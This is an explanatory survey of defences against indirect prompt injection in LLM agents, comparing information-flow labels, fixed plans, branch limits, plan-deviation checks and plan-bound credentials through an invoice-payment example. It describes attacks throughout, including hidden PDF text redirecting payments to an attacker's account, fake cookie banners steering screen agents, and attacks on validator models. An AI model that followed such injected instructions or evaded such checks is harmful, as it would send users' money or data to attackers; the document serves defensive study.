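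That case is near the limit of what tracking can do. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit CaMeL with fully protecting the choice of actions and the flow of data, but give it no credit for what they call judgment integrity, which requires an agent's decision to stay the same when someone adds irrelevant persuasion to a document. If Dana asked which of two quotes was better value, boastful text in a PDF could sway the answer without breaking any rule about data.

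### FIDES and the option to look

CaMeL's planner never sees a tool's result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible Microsoft system whose planner chooses its next action after each result. FIDES keeps a single label, the context label, for everything the planner has read so far. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

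It does this field by field. In a list of Dana's emails, the planner might see the timestamps, which the mail system generates, while the subjects and bodies stay hidden. The planner then has three ways to use a hidden value.

- It can pass the variable to a tool, and the value's label goes with it.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable. The answer becomes another hidden variable.
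- It can inspect the variable and read the text. This makes the whole context untrusted, and under a strict policy the agent can take no more consequential actions, such as payments.

The third option lets an agent finish a task that ends in reading. If Dana asks what a supplier said about a late delivery, the planner can open the email and answer her, because it has no dangerous actions left to take.

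Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and an attack written with knowledge of the agent's tool names. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The benchmark's scorer reported three successes with the checks on, but they examined these by hand and rejected them. However, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell.

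| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text from the planner recovered part of the loss in every setting except travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

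The zero might not hold for Dana, because the policies Costa and colleagues used in these tests did not check tool arguments. They checked only whether the planner had decided on the call in a trusted context. If Dana's planner passed the hidden account number straight to the payment tool without reading it, those policies would allow the payment to account B. Costa and colleagues also describe stricter policies that require every argument of a consequential call to be trusted. FIDES can enforce these because each argument carries its own label, but somebody has to write them, and the published utility figures don't include any loss of utility they would cause.

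Hiding untrusted text from the planner can also lead it to make decisions with too little evidence. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner judged the transactions by their amounts alone, never opened the untrusted subject lines, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

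FIDES doesn't stop implicit flows, so an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something about the hidden data. Costa and colleagues chose to accept this because a rule that also covered implicit flows would block most useful actions after the agent had accessed anything secret.

### SPA and stored memory

SPA, the fixed-plan system described in the previous section, takes the stricter approach to implicit flows. It checks the labels through the entire plan before any tool runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had argued that such advance checking is difficult in CaMeL's restricted Python, because types can change while a program runs and errors can redirect it. It recommended a small purpose-built language, and SPA's language is close to that recommendation. Tool arguments can't contain calculations, and conditions can only make simple comparisons, so the checker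 can identify everything each step depends on.

SPA gives each step a second label for the decisions that led to it. Inside a loop over untrusted invoices, every action counts as untrusted, whatever its arguments. The checker would therefore correctly reject Dana's original plan, but it would also reject the safer plan that starts from purchase orders, because whether each payment happens depends on an untrusted invoice. The company could lower the trust level that the payment tool requires, but SPA sets one level for the whole tool, so this would also allow payments to account B. Girrens and Wang list separate trust requirements for each argument as a possible improvement.

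The AgentDojo results show the same tradeoff. With the label checks on, the four banking attacks that had succeeded against the fixed plan all failed, and SPA's attack success rate was zero in 949 attempts. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of all runs stopped at the label check, usually because the plan fed an untrusted result into a tool that required trusted input. If even one step fails the check, SPA does not try another plan, because repeated attempts might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes.

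SPA's main addition is keeping trust labels on data stored in memory. If Dana's agent stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, hiding the text from the planner doesn't protect the account number. Many agents would save the number as plain text, with no record that it came from a stranger's PDF. SPA saves the "untrusted" label with the number, so when Tuesday's plan retrieves the invoice, the payment fails just as it would have on Monday.

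To test this, Girrens and Wang created AgentDojo-MQ, which rewrites AgentDojo's 97 tasks as conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests need earlier results. SPA completed 62.5% of these tasks with the checks off and 35.3% with them on. When an earlier request had saved the needed item, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without checks and 89.9% with them. With the checks on, 0.2% of 949 attack attempts succeeded, which is about two. Two of the recorded successes were travel runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan, so the true rate may well be zero.

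The result is weaker evidence about memory than it looks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack mostly targets fresh tool results and hardly tests stored ones. In a comparison run, they turned the checks off and showed the planner the stored values themselves, which should have made delayed attacks easier, but only 0.6% succeeded.

### Separate authority for each field

In a payment call, a wrong account number loses the money, while a wrong word in the memo line usually does no harm. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) bases its design, CXI, on this difference. CXI lets the model propose anything, and a gate just before the tool checks whether each field has the authority it needs.

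The company first sorts every tool's fields by the data they can accept. Protected fields, such as the payee's account, accept only trusted values or "typed releases". A typed release is a value that trusted code has taken from an untrusted source, checked, and approved for one field. For example, Dana's company could release an invoice number for the payment reference, and the gate would reject the same number anywhere else. Other fields can hold "opaque data", which is text that the tool copies without acting on it. A sentence from the PDF could go in the memo line, but another agent that later reads the memo has to treat the sentence as untrusted.

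The gate also checks whether the call should happen at all. Each action needs its own permit, which the gate uses up before the tool runs. This would stop a compromised model from paying the same correct invoice six times, which labels on the arguments alone would not prevent. Some arguments are small programs, such as a database command or a change to source code. For these, trusted code works out and approves the exact effect, and the gate blocks anything with a different effect.

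Santos-Grueiro's tests mostly measure whether any action reaches a tool without the authority that the policy requires. On AgentDojo, 720 runs produced 204 authorized executions and no unauthorized ones. The agents safely completed 199 tasks, but that total covers six defence settings, so it isn't a completion rate for CXI. A second test, which used 400 tasks in code repositories, also recorded no unauthorized executions, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. In the other 169 tasks, the model's output was unreadable 73 times, the gate found no authorized effect 61 times, and the agent did something permitted but wrong 35 times.

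A working gate should score zero on this measure almost by definition, even with a bad policy, because the policy defines what counts as an escape. What the models proposed before the gate acted is more informative. In one adversarial test, open-weight models chose an unauthorized value in 196 of 300 cases. Explaining the policy in the prompt cut that to 67, which is still far too many for a payments department.

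Santos-Grueiro also compared CXI with simpler mechanisms on 20 hand-built attacks. A rough version of argument-by-argument tracking stopped 12, and CXI stopped all 20. The simpler mechanisms were approximations, and the comparison did not include CaMeL or FIDES themselves. Requiring well-formed output did not block attacker-derived values by itself. They got through in all 192 test cases, because a value such as account B can come from an attacker and still fit the required format.

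### Who writes the policies

All four systems depend on people labelling the sources and setting the rules correctly, and Santos-Grueiro gives an idea of how much work that is. The policies for 24 tools covered 149 fields and needed 141 tests of the checking code. A first audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious. They included approvals that accepted ordinary prose, free-text fields that were too permissive, and payloads that nobody had marked as able to cause an effect. A specialist had written these policies for a research project. A company adding new tools every month would presumably make more mistakes and audit less often.

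CaMeL's Python policies can express almost any rule, but Girrens and Wang object that its guarantee then depends on the quality of each separate function. SPA applies one rule everywhere and needs only a trust level and a secrecy level for each tool. This makes it easier to review, but it also means SPA can't distinguish between the two invoice plans. For a handful of tools that move money, writing field-by-field rules seems worth the effort.

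Some researchers try to reduce the labour, and the over-cautious labels, by working out what influenced each call. In *AGENTARMOR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) let the agent run in its normal loop and rebuild a graph of the inputs each action depended on. They report an attack success rate of 3% on AgentDojo, with utility down by about 1%. But their software has to infer some of those dependencies, and if it misses the link between the PDF and the account number, the payment appears safe. A 3% attack success rate may be acceptable for calendar invitations, but it is high for bank transfers.

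### Ways to raise a label

If labels can only become more restrictive, they eventually block everything, so each system needs a way to approve an untrusted value for a particular use. Researchers call this endorsement when it raises trust and declassification when it allows more readers. Attackers can target each method of approval.

**Comparison with a trusted record.** Code can check the account on the invoice against the supplier file and approve it if they match. This is the best option for Dana, and in effect it ignores the PDF whenever it disagrees with the file. It fails for a new supplier with no entry. Checking only the account's format would be useless, because account B would pass.

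FIDES can include a value's type in its label, so a policy might reject free text from a PDF but accept a yes or no, on the grounds that a single bit can't carry an instruction. The planner could then ask "Does this email contain an invoice for order 1187?" and act on the answer. The attacker still controls that answer, so the planner should only ask questions where a false answer would do little harm, which rules out "Has the finance director approved this?" Answers can also be combined, and 34 yes-or-no answers are enough to specify any ten-digit account number. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of the planner they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so their experiments don't show how well the idea works.

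**Authenticated senders.** A mail server can verify that a message came from the supplier's domain, and a company could trust certain fields on that basis. This protects against strangers but not against someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

**Asking the user.** *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with an agent called PRUDENTIA, which has access to the policies and can ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. In the paper's example, an email contains a to-do list with ten items, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately.

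Kolluri and colleagues also make a fair criticism of how researchers measure the drawbacks of these defences. Researchers usually compare a secured agent working alone with an unsecured agent that, in practice, would have to ask permission before any consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues instead count the approvals each agent needs. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that had to ask about every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing approval. Labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1% and PRUDENTIA to 59.1%, so by this measure the labels reduce the work people have to do. However, the experiment involved no real people. It assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful run and counted only those runs.

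Endorsing a whole document is riskier for Dana than the to-do example suggests. If she endorses the PDF, she also endorses the white text she can't see, and the planner treats it as trusted. It would be safer to ask her to endorse only the extracted account number, shown next to the one on file. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent shortcut for secrets, because Kolluri and colleagues decided that whether to release private information depends too much on the situation. A person has to approve each call that would release it.

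### When the user wants the document obeyed

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. Dana might forward a letter from the landlord and say "do what this asks". Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by scheduling a payment. Once FIDES's planner reads the file, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues consider these failures intended behavior. They classify about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of office tasks, as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

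Qu and colleagues try to allow for such requests in their definition of a secure agent. If the user explicitly gives authority to a document, actions that follow from it count as authorized "within the delegated scope". That seems right in principle, but Dana's four words don't specify a scope. She probably means that the agent may pay this month's rent to the landlord's usual account, and almost certainly not that it may pay any amount to any account the letter names. The company can't separate these two permissions by labeling the letter. It could instead let the agent use the letter to select from actions the company has already limited, such as paying a known landlord up to the usual rent. A letter announcing new bank details would then go back to Dana, who should phone the landlord before she endorses anything.

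## Changing the plan partway through a task

One of the PDFs in Dana's mailbox turns out to be a credit note. The supplier she owes 4,200 euros overcharged her by 600, so she should pay only 3,600. Her plan matches invoices to purchase orders and pays them, but it has no step for a credit note. The plan will either skip the credit note and overpay, or stop.

Many tasks require a change of plan partway through, such as when a website shows an unexpected form or a program fails a test. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that each patch to a faulty program changes what the next failure looks like, so nobody can plan the whole repair beforehand. Of the AgentDyn tasks that *AutoDojo* counts as not fully specified, 30 leave a value open and 12 leave the action itself open.

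To improve its plan partway through a task, an agent has to use what it has just learned, which may have come from an attacker. SPA never replans, because Girrens and Wang regard repeated planning as a feedback channel for hostile content. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that plans written in isolation, even with branches, are "not a complete solution" for security or usefulness. Compromises between these positions differ mainly in what they let the planner see.

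| Option | What the planner learns from untrusted content | What decides on a change |
|---|---|---|
| Branches written in advance | Nothing | The interpreter, using a quarantined model's answers |
| Typed answers | A yes or no, a number or an item from a list | The planner |
| Planning from trusted results | Nothing, though it reads trusted results | The planner |
| Checking deviations | Nothing, but the acting model reads everything | A rule or a second model |
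| Asking the user | Only what the user passes on | The user |

### How much an attacker can choose

The planner can write branches in advance, such as steps to follow if a document turns out to be a credit note. A quarantined model later classifies the document, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. Hostile text can still influence which branch runs, though it can't add a new one.

Suppose a plan makes *n* decisions that depend on untrusted content, and decision *i* has *b*ᵢ branches. An attacker who controls every answer can choose among at most

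*b*₁ × *b*₂ × … × *b*ₙ paths.

Three decisions with four branches each give 4³ = 64 paths, or 6 bits of influence, which is far too little to encode a new instruction or an account number.

Six bits can be harmless or serious, depending on what the branches do. If each decision files a PDF in one of four folders, the worst of the 64 outcomes is that the PDFs are misfiled. If one branch pays an invoice that has no purchase order, the attacker needs only the two bits that select it. A designer should therefore check the worst path first. The number of bits matters most when later steps can assemble the answers into a value, such as an account number. Loops raise that number quickly. A four-way decision repeated for 20 PDFs gives about a trillion paths, or 40 bits, if one attacker wrote all 20.

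A builder can also show the planner each answer before it writes the next part of the plan. If the answer can only be yes or no, the attacker can choose between only two continuations, as with two branches written in advance. That limit disappears if the answer may contain free text. The planner no longer has to write steps for cases that never arise, but nobody can inspect the whole plan before it starts.

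### Agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and sends mouse clicks and keystrokes. Planning in advance is especially hard here, because the planner can't know where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. The planner has no access to the screen. It writes a program that repeatedly calls a quarantined vision model to describe the screen, then calls another quarantined model to check whether the description meets a predicted condition, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The interpreter uses the true-or-false result to select a branch before clicking.

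The plans become very long. They average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for CaMeL plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consists of fallbacks that don't run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. One test used 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With Claude operating the screen under an isolated planner, the agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Reaching the second figure in practice would require somebody to tell which attempt worked, and an agent can't safely make five attempts at a bank transfer. They also report a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but this seems to compare three attempts by the protected agent with one by the ordinary agent.

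A web page can't give the isolated planner new instructions, but it can still mislead the model that reads the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertiser draws a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan sensibly includes a branch for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site, even though it took only actions that were in the plan.

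Two defences failed in testing. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught simple advertisements, which the code labelled as such, but missed a more elaborate kind whose code also imitated a cookie banner. The second asked an independent model to confirm what the first had found. Advertisements with slightly altered pixels got past it, even with settings strict enough to cause many false alarms. Both checks use models to judge content that the attacker controls.

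### Limiting what each branch may do

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, accept that an attacker may choose which branch the agent takes, so they limit what each branch can do. In their system, COBRA, the planner attaches permitted destinations, tools and values to each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. Ordinary code then checks outgoing web requests and MCP calls against those limits. It doesn't check clicks, because the same click might open a tab or confirm a transfer. Limits accumulate through nested branches, and permissions expire when the agent leaves the branch that granted them.

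Their benchmark, STEER-Bench, has 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to medicine doses. On the 74 attack cases that ordinary screen agents can run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a ReAct agent and 89.5% against an agent with an isolated planner but no limits on branches. None of the 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the performance of the agent with an isolated planner on harmless tasks.

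The zero is weak evidence, as CXI's was, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the action breaks the limits in force at that point. The 89.5% is more informative because it shows that a fixed plan helps little when its branches accept any value.

Results on a separate benchmark, WASP, show how precise the limits must be. When COBRA had only a list of websites the agent could contact, all 14 attacks that misused one of those sites succeeded. In one, the user wanted to comment on a software issue, and the injected text instructed the agent to add an access key to the same site. COBRA blocked all 14 once it had an approved list of each site's operations. Few websites publish such lists, and somebody must keep them current. COBRA also can't enforce a limit on a price that appears on screen but not in the request, or judge the meaning of a permitted comment.

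Blind planning still reduces performance considerably. Zingrillo and colleagues ran 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld-MCP benchmark, with up to five attempts at each.

| Models | Ordinary loop | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in every role | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in every role | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as planner in COBRA | 23.5% | 36.8% |

The last row mostly reflects adding a stronger model. Sonnet 5 lost the most in spreadsheets, where it completed 35 of 47 tasks in the ordinary loop and 14 under COBRA. It did better under COBRA in an image editor and a code editor.

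Some of the loss may be recoverable. Zingrillo and colleagues had the planner write five plans from the same request and merge them into one. Of 55 tasks that had needed more than one attempt, the merged plans completed 27 on the first attempt. Merging works by adding branches to the plan, though, and each branch also needs limits.

### Planning from trusted results only

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an earlier design, f-secure, which lets the planner continue one step at a time but hides untrusted data from it. After each step, a security monitor labels every item in the result as trusted or untrusted. The planner reads the trusted items and gets only a reference number for each of the others, which it can pass to a later step without reading the item.

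In their example, a user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two messages from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The planner reads the first two and decides to notify the manager. It could not have decided this if the monitor had hidden the entire search result.

Wu and colleagues prove a property they call execution trace non-compromise. Let *q* be the user's request, π a sequence of steps, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ two collections of information that agree on everything trusted. Then

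Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₁] = Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₂].

Changing the attacker's email therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. The proof depends on correct labels. If the monitor labels everything a colleague sends as trusted, that label also covers any hidden text in a supplier's email that the colleague forwards.

Failed steps may create another gap. When a step fails, f-secure has the planner generate a different one. An attacker who can make a step fail can therefore send the planner one piece of information, that the step failed, and may affect what the planner does next. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that only make a component unavailable, but a failure that changes the plan can do more than cause delay.

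With all tool results marked untrusted, no attack in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded against f-secure with any of four models. In an ordinary agent loop, the same models followed 17.4% to 51.6% of the basic attacks. As with ACE, the absence of successful attacks follows from the design. On three small sets of harmless tool-use tasks, f-secure with GPT-4 Turbo completed 95% to 100% of the tasks, about the same as an ordinary agent. Those scores suggest that the planner could read most of the results it needed, so they are weak evidence about performance on tasks that depend on information from untrusted sources.

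For Dana, f-secure would protect the planner from the PDF but also keep the credit note from reaching it. Planning repeatedly also uses many tokens in screen agents. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES, which also plans step by step, they put its token overhead at 29.6 times the undefended agent's use, compared with 1.88 times for their single-plan design.

### Checking each departure from the plan

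*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the acting model read everything and checks what it then tries to do. A separate planner first writes the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments, based on the request. If the acting model proposes a call outside that sequence, DRIFT's response depends on what the tool does.

- If the tool only reads data, the call goes ahead.
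- If the tool changes data or affects someone outside, a model called the validator judges whether the call fits the user's request. An approved call becomes part of the plan.
- If the validator rejects the call, DRIFT asks the user. In the tests, this counted as a refusal.

Another model, the isolator, checks each tool result for instructions that conflict with the request, and ordinary software masks them before the agent stores the text. Li and colleagues tested the parts on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, adding them one at a time.

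| Version | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Fixed plan with validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

Allowing changes to the plan recovered about 15 percentage points of completed tasks, but it also made attacks about two and a half times as likely to succeed until the isolator removed most of them. The fixed and flexible versions did about equally well on tasks with up to two tool calls, but the fixed version did much worse on tasks with three or more.

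The validator and the isolator are both models that an attacker might fool. Li and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on the isolator, which they consider the only part open to attack. One used a manually written message telling the isolator that there was nothing to remove, and the other used an automated method that rewords attacks. The success rate rose only to about 2% in each case. The validator should be tested separately, because it judges calls proposed by a model that has read the hostile text. Before these adaptive attacks, banking had the highest attack success rate of the four settings, at 4.9%.

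Allowing every read is also risky. A tool that fetches web pages can send private data out in the URL it requests, and a harmless-looking search can bring the supplier list into the model's context.

*PlanGuard* is stricter, because its code blocks every unplanned tool and a model judges only unexpected arguments to planned tools. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero, even though the experimenters had told the agent to obey commands in tool results. The code alone also cut the rate to zero, but it raised false alarms in 27% of one group of cases and 38% of another. Adding the model reduced those false alarm rates to 1.0% and 3.3%.

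So the experiment shows that the model reduces false alarms, but not that it can resist an attacker. The model also reads the agent's stated reasons for each call, and a compromised agent could write persuasive ones. *PlanGuard* argues that strict formats would keep hostile text out of the arguments, but this doesn't cover the stated reasons, and the paper reports no test of an adaptive attack. It also concedes that for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", the planner has nothing to check the account number against.

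### Asking the user to approve a new plan

COBRA asks the user questions before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the request lacks an important value and no trusted source can supply it, the user provides it for that request only. Asking first keeps hostile text from influencing the questions, but it works only for gaps that the planner can foresee.

When a surprise comes later, the software could tell Dana that the plan has no step for a credit note and ask what she wants to do. Her answer, "deduct it from the next payment", goes to the isolated planner with her original request, and the planner writes a new plan without reading the PDF. This would be safer than showing her a new plan written by a model that has read the PDF, which would leave her to find any malicious step herself.

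Ordinary code should then show her which steps and values have changed, and the interpreter should run only the version she approved. It should also cancel the old plan's unused permissions. Otherwise, the agent might pay both 4,200 and 3,600 euros. None of these experiments measured how well people judge such changes, and people who get too many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

### The credit note under two options

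With branches written in advance, Dana's plan could be:

```
1  for each attachment:
       kind, order_number, amount = read_document(attachment)
           -> kind is "invoice", "credit note" or "other"
       if kind is "credit note":  hold(order_number)
       if kind is "other":        add_to_list(attachment)
2  for each order due this week and not on hold:
       if an invoice matches its number and amount:
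           schedule_payment(order.supplier, order.amount,
                            account_on_file)
3  show_dana(held_orders, list)
```

The genuine credit note puts the 4,200-euro payment on hold, and Dana arranges to pay 3,600. The plan holds the payment instead of deducting the credit automatically because the 600-euro figure is also untrusted. A stranger could delay a real supplier's payment by sending a false credit note. If the quarantined model misclassifies the real credit note, the company overpays by 600 euros. With 20 attachments of three possible kinds, an attacker who wrote them all could choose among about 3.5 billion combinations, but none sends money to account B.

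DRIFT could handle the credit note even if nobody had foreseen it. The agent reads the PDF and proposes a call to record a credit of 600 euros. The call changes data, so the validator compares it with "pay this week's invoices" and probably approves it. The agent then pays 3,600 euros, and Dana doesn't have to do anything.

Now suppose the white text contains a claim that the supplier has changed banks and an instruction to update the supplier file before paying. The call to update the file also changes data and sounds related to paying invoices. If the isolator misses the text and the validator approves the call, account B becomes the account on file. Every later payment to that supplier would then go to the attacker without breaking the company's rule. The company should therefore prevent any plan change the agent proposes from using certain tools, including the one that edits supplier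 accounts.

### Choosing an option for a task

Branches written in advance suit payments, payroll and other work with serious consequences and familiar exceptions. Each branch needs its own limits, and anything unfamiliar should go to a person. Typed answers suit jobs such as sorting customer messages, where a few categories determine what happens next and a wrong category does little damage.

Planning from trusted results works best when the important facts come from the company's own systems, as when an agent preparing a weekly report retrieves more detail if sales have fallen. It is a poor choice for work that is mainly reading strangers' documents.

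Checking deviations from the plan is more useful for open-ended research or comparing hotels, where the agent has to follow what it finds and a person will read the result before acting on it. A success rate of one or two attacks in a hundred is too high for an agent that can make bank transfers unsupervised. Asking the user is usually best for rare exceptions that depend on something only the user knows.

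Programming agents need freedom to change their plans, combined with limits on what they can affect. They have to read test failures, which can quote code written by strangers, so hiding untrusted results would often hide the problem they are meant to fix. A builder could let such an agent revise its plan freely inside an isolated copy of the project, with no passwords or outside connections, and have a person review the finished change before it reaches the real project.

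## Tying credentials to the steps of the plan

A plan protects Dana only if the executor has no other way to reach the bank. Suppose the planner has written a good plan, but the executor's process also holds a token with the scope `payments:create`, valid for the whole run. If a malicious PDF takes over that process through a bug in the PDF reader, the attacker's code can use the token to send the bank a request to pay account B. The attacker doesn't need to change the plan because the bank checks only the token.

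Narrow credentials alone don't stop an attacker who can change the plan. Suppose the executor has no standing token and must request one for each payment. If the executor can also edit the plan, an attacker who controls it can add a step that pays 4,200 euros to account B and request a token for that payment. The token expires in 30 seconds and works only once, but the attacker still gets the money unless a separate rule restricts payee accounts.

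A commenter on NIST's August post writes that an agent that switches tools or finds another route to its goal may leave the work it was authorized to do without anyone noticing, even though every identity is known and each authorization is valid. One remedy is to issue credentials only for steps of a plan that the executor can't edit.

### A combined design

The design below combines published parts and doesn't describe an existing system. It gives the planner and the executor separate workload identities with rights that don't overlap.

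| Component | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Register a plan | Call tools or request tokens |
| Executor | Request tokens and call tools | Register or edit a plan |
| Token service | Issue a token for a registered step | Call tools that change anything, or edit a plan |
| Gateway (the enforcement point) | Check tokens, forward calls and record finished steps | Issue step tokens or edit a plan |

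One of Dana's payments would go as follows.

1. **Registration.** The planner writes the plan before anyone opens an email, and sends it to a registry. For each step, the plan names the tool, the resource, the limits on the arguments and the number of calls. The registry stores the plan with its hash and accepts no edits.
2. **Request.** The executor proves its identity and asks for a token for step 4, the payment step, and purchase order 1187.
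3. **Issue.** The token service finds step 4 in the registered plan and confirms that the gateway has recorded the earlier steps as finished. It looks up the order and the supplier file itself, then writes the amount and account A into the token.
4. **Call.** The executor sends the payment call with the token and proof that it holds the matching private key.
5. **Check.** The gateway compares the call with the token and the registered plan, and marks the token as used. It then forwards the call with the bank's own credential, which the executor never receives.

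The main fields of the token might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-executor" },
  "aud": "https://gateway.company.example",
  "plan": "sha256:9c41...",
  "step": 4,
  "tool": "schedule_payment",
  "arguments": { "order": "1187", "amount": "4200.00",
                 "currency": "EUR", "account": "A" },
  "max_calls": 1,
  "exp": 1791367230,
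  "cnf": { "jkt": "..." }
}
```

The `plan` field holds the plan's hash, and `cnf` holds a fingerprint of the executor's public key. A company could issue these tokens through token exchange, or extend Transaction Tokens to carry the plan and step.

The company's standing rules still apply. Let *C* be the set of requests that those rules allow the invoice agent to make, and *S*ᵢ the set that step *i* of the plan allows. The token for step *i* may then permit only a set *T*ᵢ for which

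*T*ᵢ ⊆ *S*ᵢ ∩ *C*.

The executor can take an action only if both the plan and the company's rules allow it, so a carelessly written plan can't authorize anything the rules forbid. Even if a rule allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to registered suppliers, the executor can make only the payments in the plan.

Most of the parts of this design exist separately. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues signed tokens limited by action, resource, lifetime and number of calls, and checks them at a gateway. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) ties each token to a step in a workflow. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which concerns software development by people and agents, validators issue tokens that agents can't create, and each token covers a single dispatch. This design combines these parts by tying the tokens to a plan that an isolated planner writes for one request, and by relying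 on the gateway's record of finished steps instead of the executor's.

The number of payments isn't known when the planner registers the plan, so step 4 has to read "once for each purchase order due this week", with a separate token for each order. If Dana approves a change of plan partway through, the planner registers a new version and the token service stops issuing tokens for the old one. The service should count payments by purchase order, so the agent can't pay the same order under both versions.

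If the bank's connection drops after the gateway has used up a token, the executor can't determine whether the payment went through, and retrying with a fresh token might pay twice. Sending the order number as a unique payment reference prevents a double payment if the bank rejects repeated references. A run that pauses overnight also needs fresh tokens. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, a paused session doesn't keep its tokens, and the validators check again when it resumes because circumstances may have changed.

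### The invoice plan with a compromised executor

In this scenario, the attacker fully controls the executor and can run code in its process, read its memory and use its private key, but can't alter the planner, the registry, the token service, the gateway or the company's records. The plan has the same five steps, except that step 4 now takes the account from the supplier file.

| Step | What the executor can still do | What the gateway refuses |
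|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the mailbox | Hide messages or claim that there were none | Searching other folders or earlier weeks |
| 2. Read the invoices | Return false invoice numbers and amounts | Opening files outside this week's invoices |
| 3. Match purchase orders | Miss a real match or invent one | Editing an order |
| 4. Schedule payments | Delay or skip a payment, or pay a due order that has no invoice | Paying account B, changing an amount or paying an order twice |
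| 5. Show Dana the result | Give her a false report | Sending the report to anyone else |

The executor also can't add a step to email the supplier list, and a token for one step doesn't work for another. At most, it can misdirect the total of the orders due that week, and all of that money goes to real suppliers in the right amounts. An outsider gains nothing, but a dishonest supplier with an open order could get paid for goods it never sent.

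Withheld payments are harder to prevent, since no credential can force a program to act. The gateway can at least raise an alarm when a registered plan hasn't finished by its deadline. It can also show Dana its own list of completed payments, so she doesn't have to rely on the executor's report.

Tokens do little to stop leaks of what the executor has already read. It has this week's invoices, with prices and supplier names, and could send them out without the company's mail tool if its container can connect to the internet. The company must therefore block every connection from the container except the one to the gateway. Permitted calls can also leak data. If the executor could write anything in a payment's reference field, it could send one supplier's prices to another, so the token should also set the contents of that field. The full supplier list is safer because the token service looks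 up the accounts and the executor sees only the ones it is paying.

All of this depends on the gateway being the only route to the tools. If someone leaves an old API key for the bank in a configuration file, the attacker can use it to call the bank directly.

### What AgentCap's tests found

Of the published designs with test results, AgentCap comes closest to tying credentials to the steps of a plan. Its example policy for sending money allows one call within 30 seconds and protects the recipient's account. The gate rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content, so it would refuse account B. The model must also declare a purpose from an approved list, such as "pay_bill". A compromised model can declare an approved purpose too, so protection depends on the other checks.

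Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it on AgentDojo's 949 attack cases and InjecAgent's 1,054. The last column gives the fall in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, AgentCap | Loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
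| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
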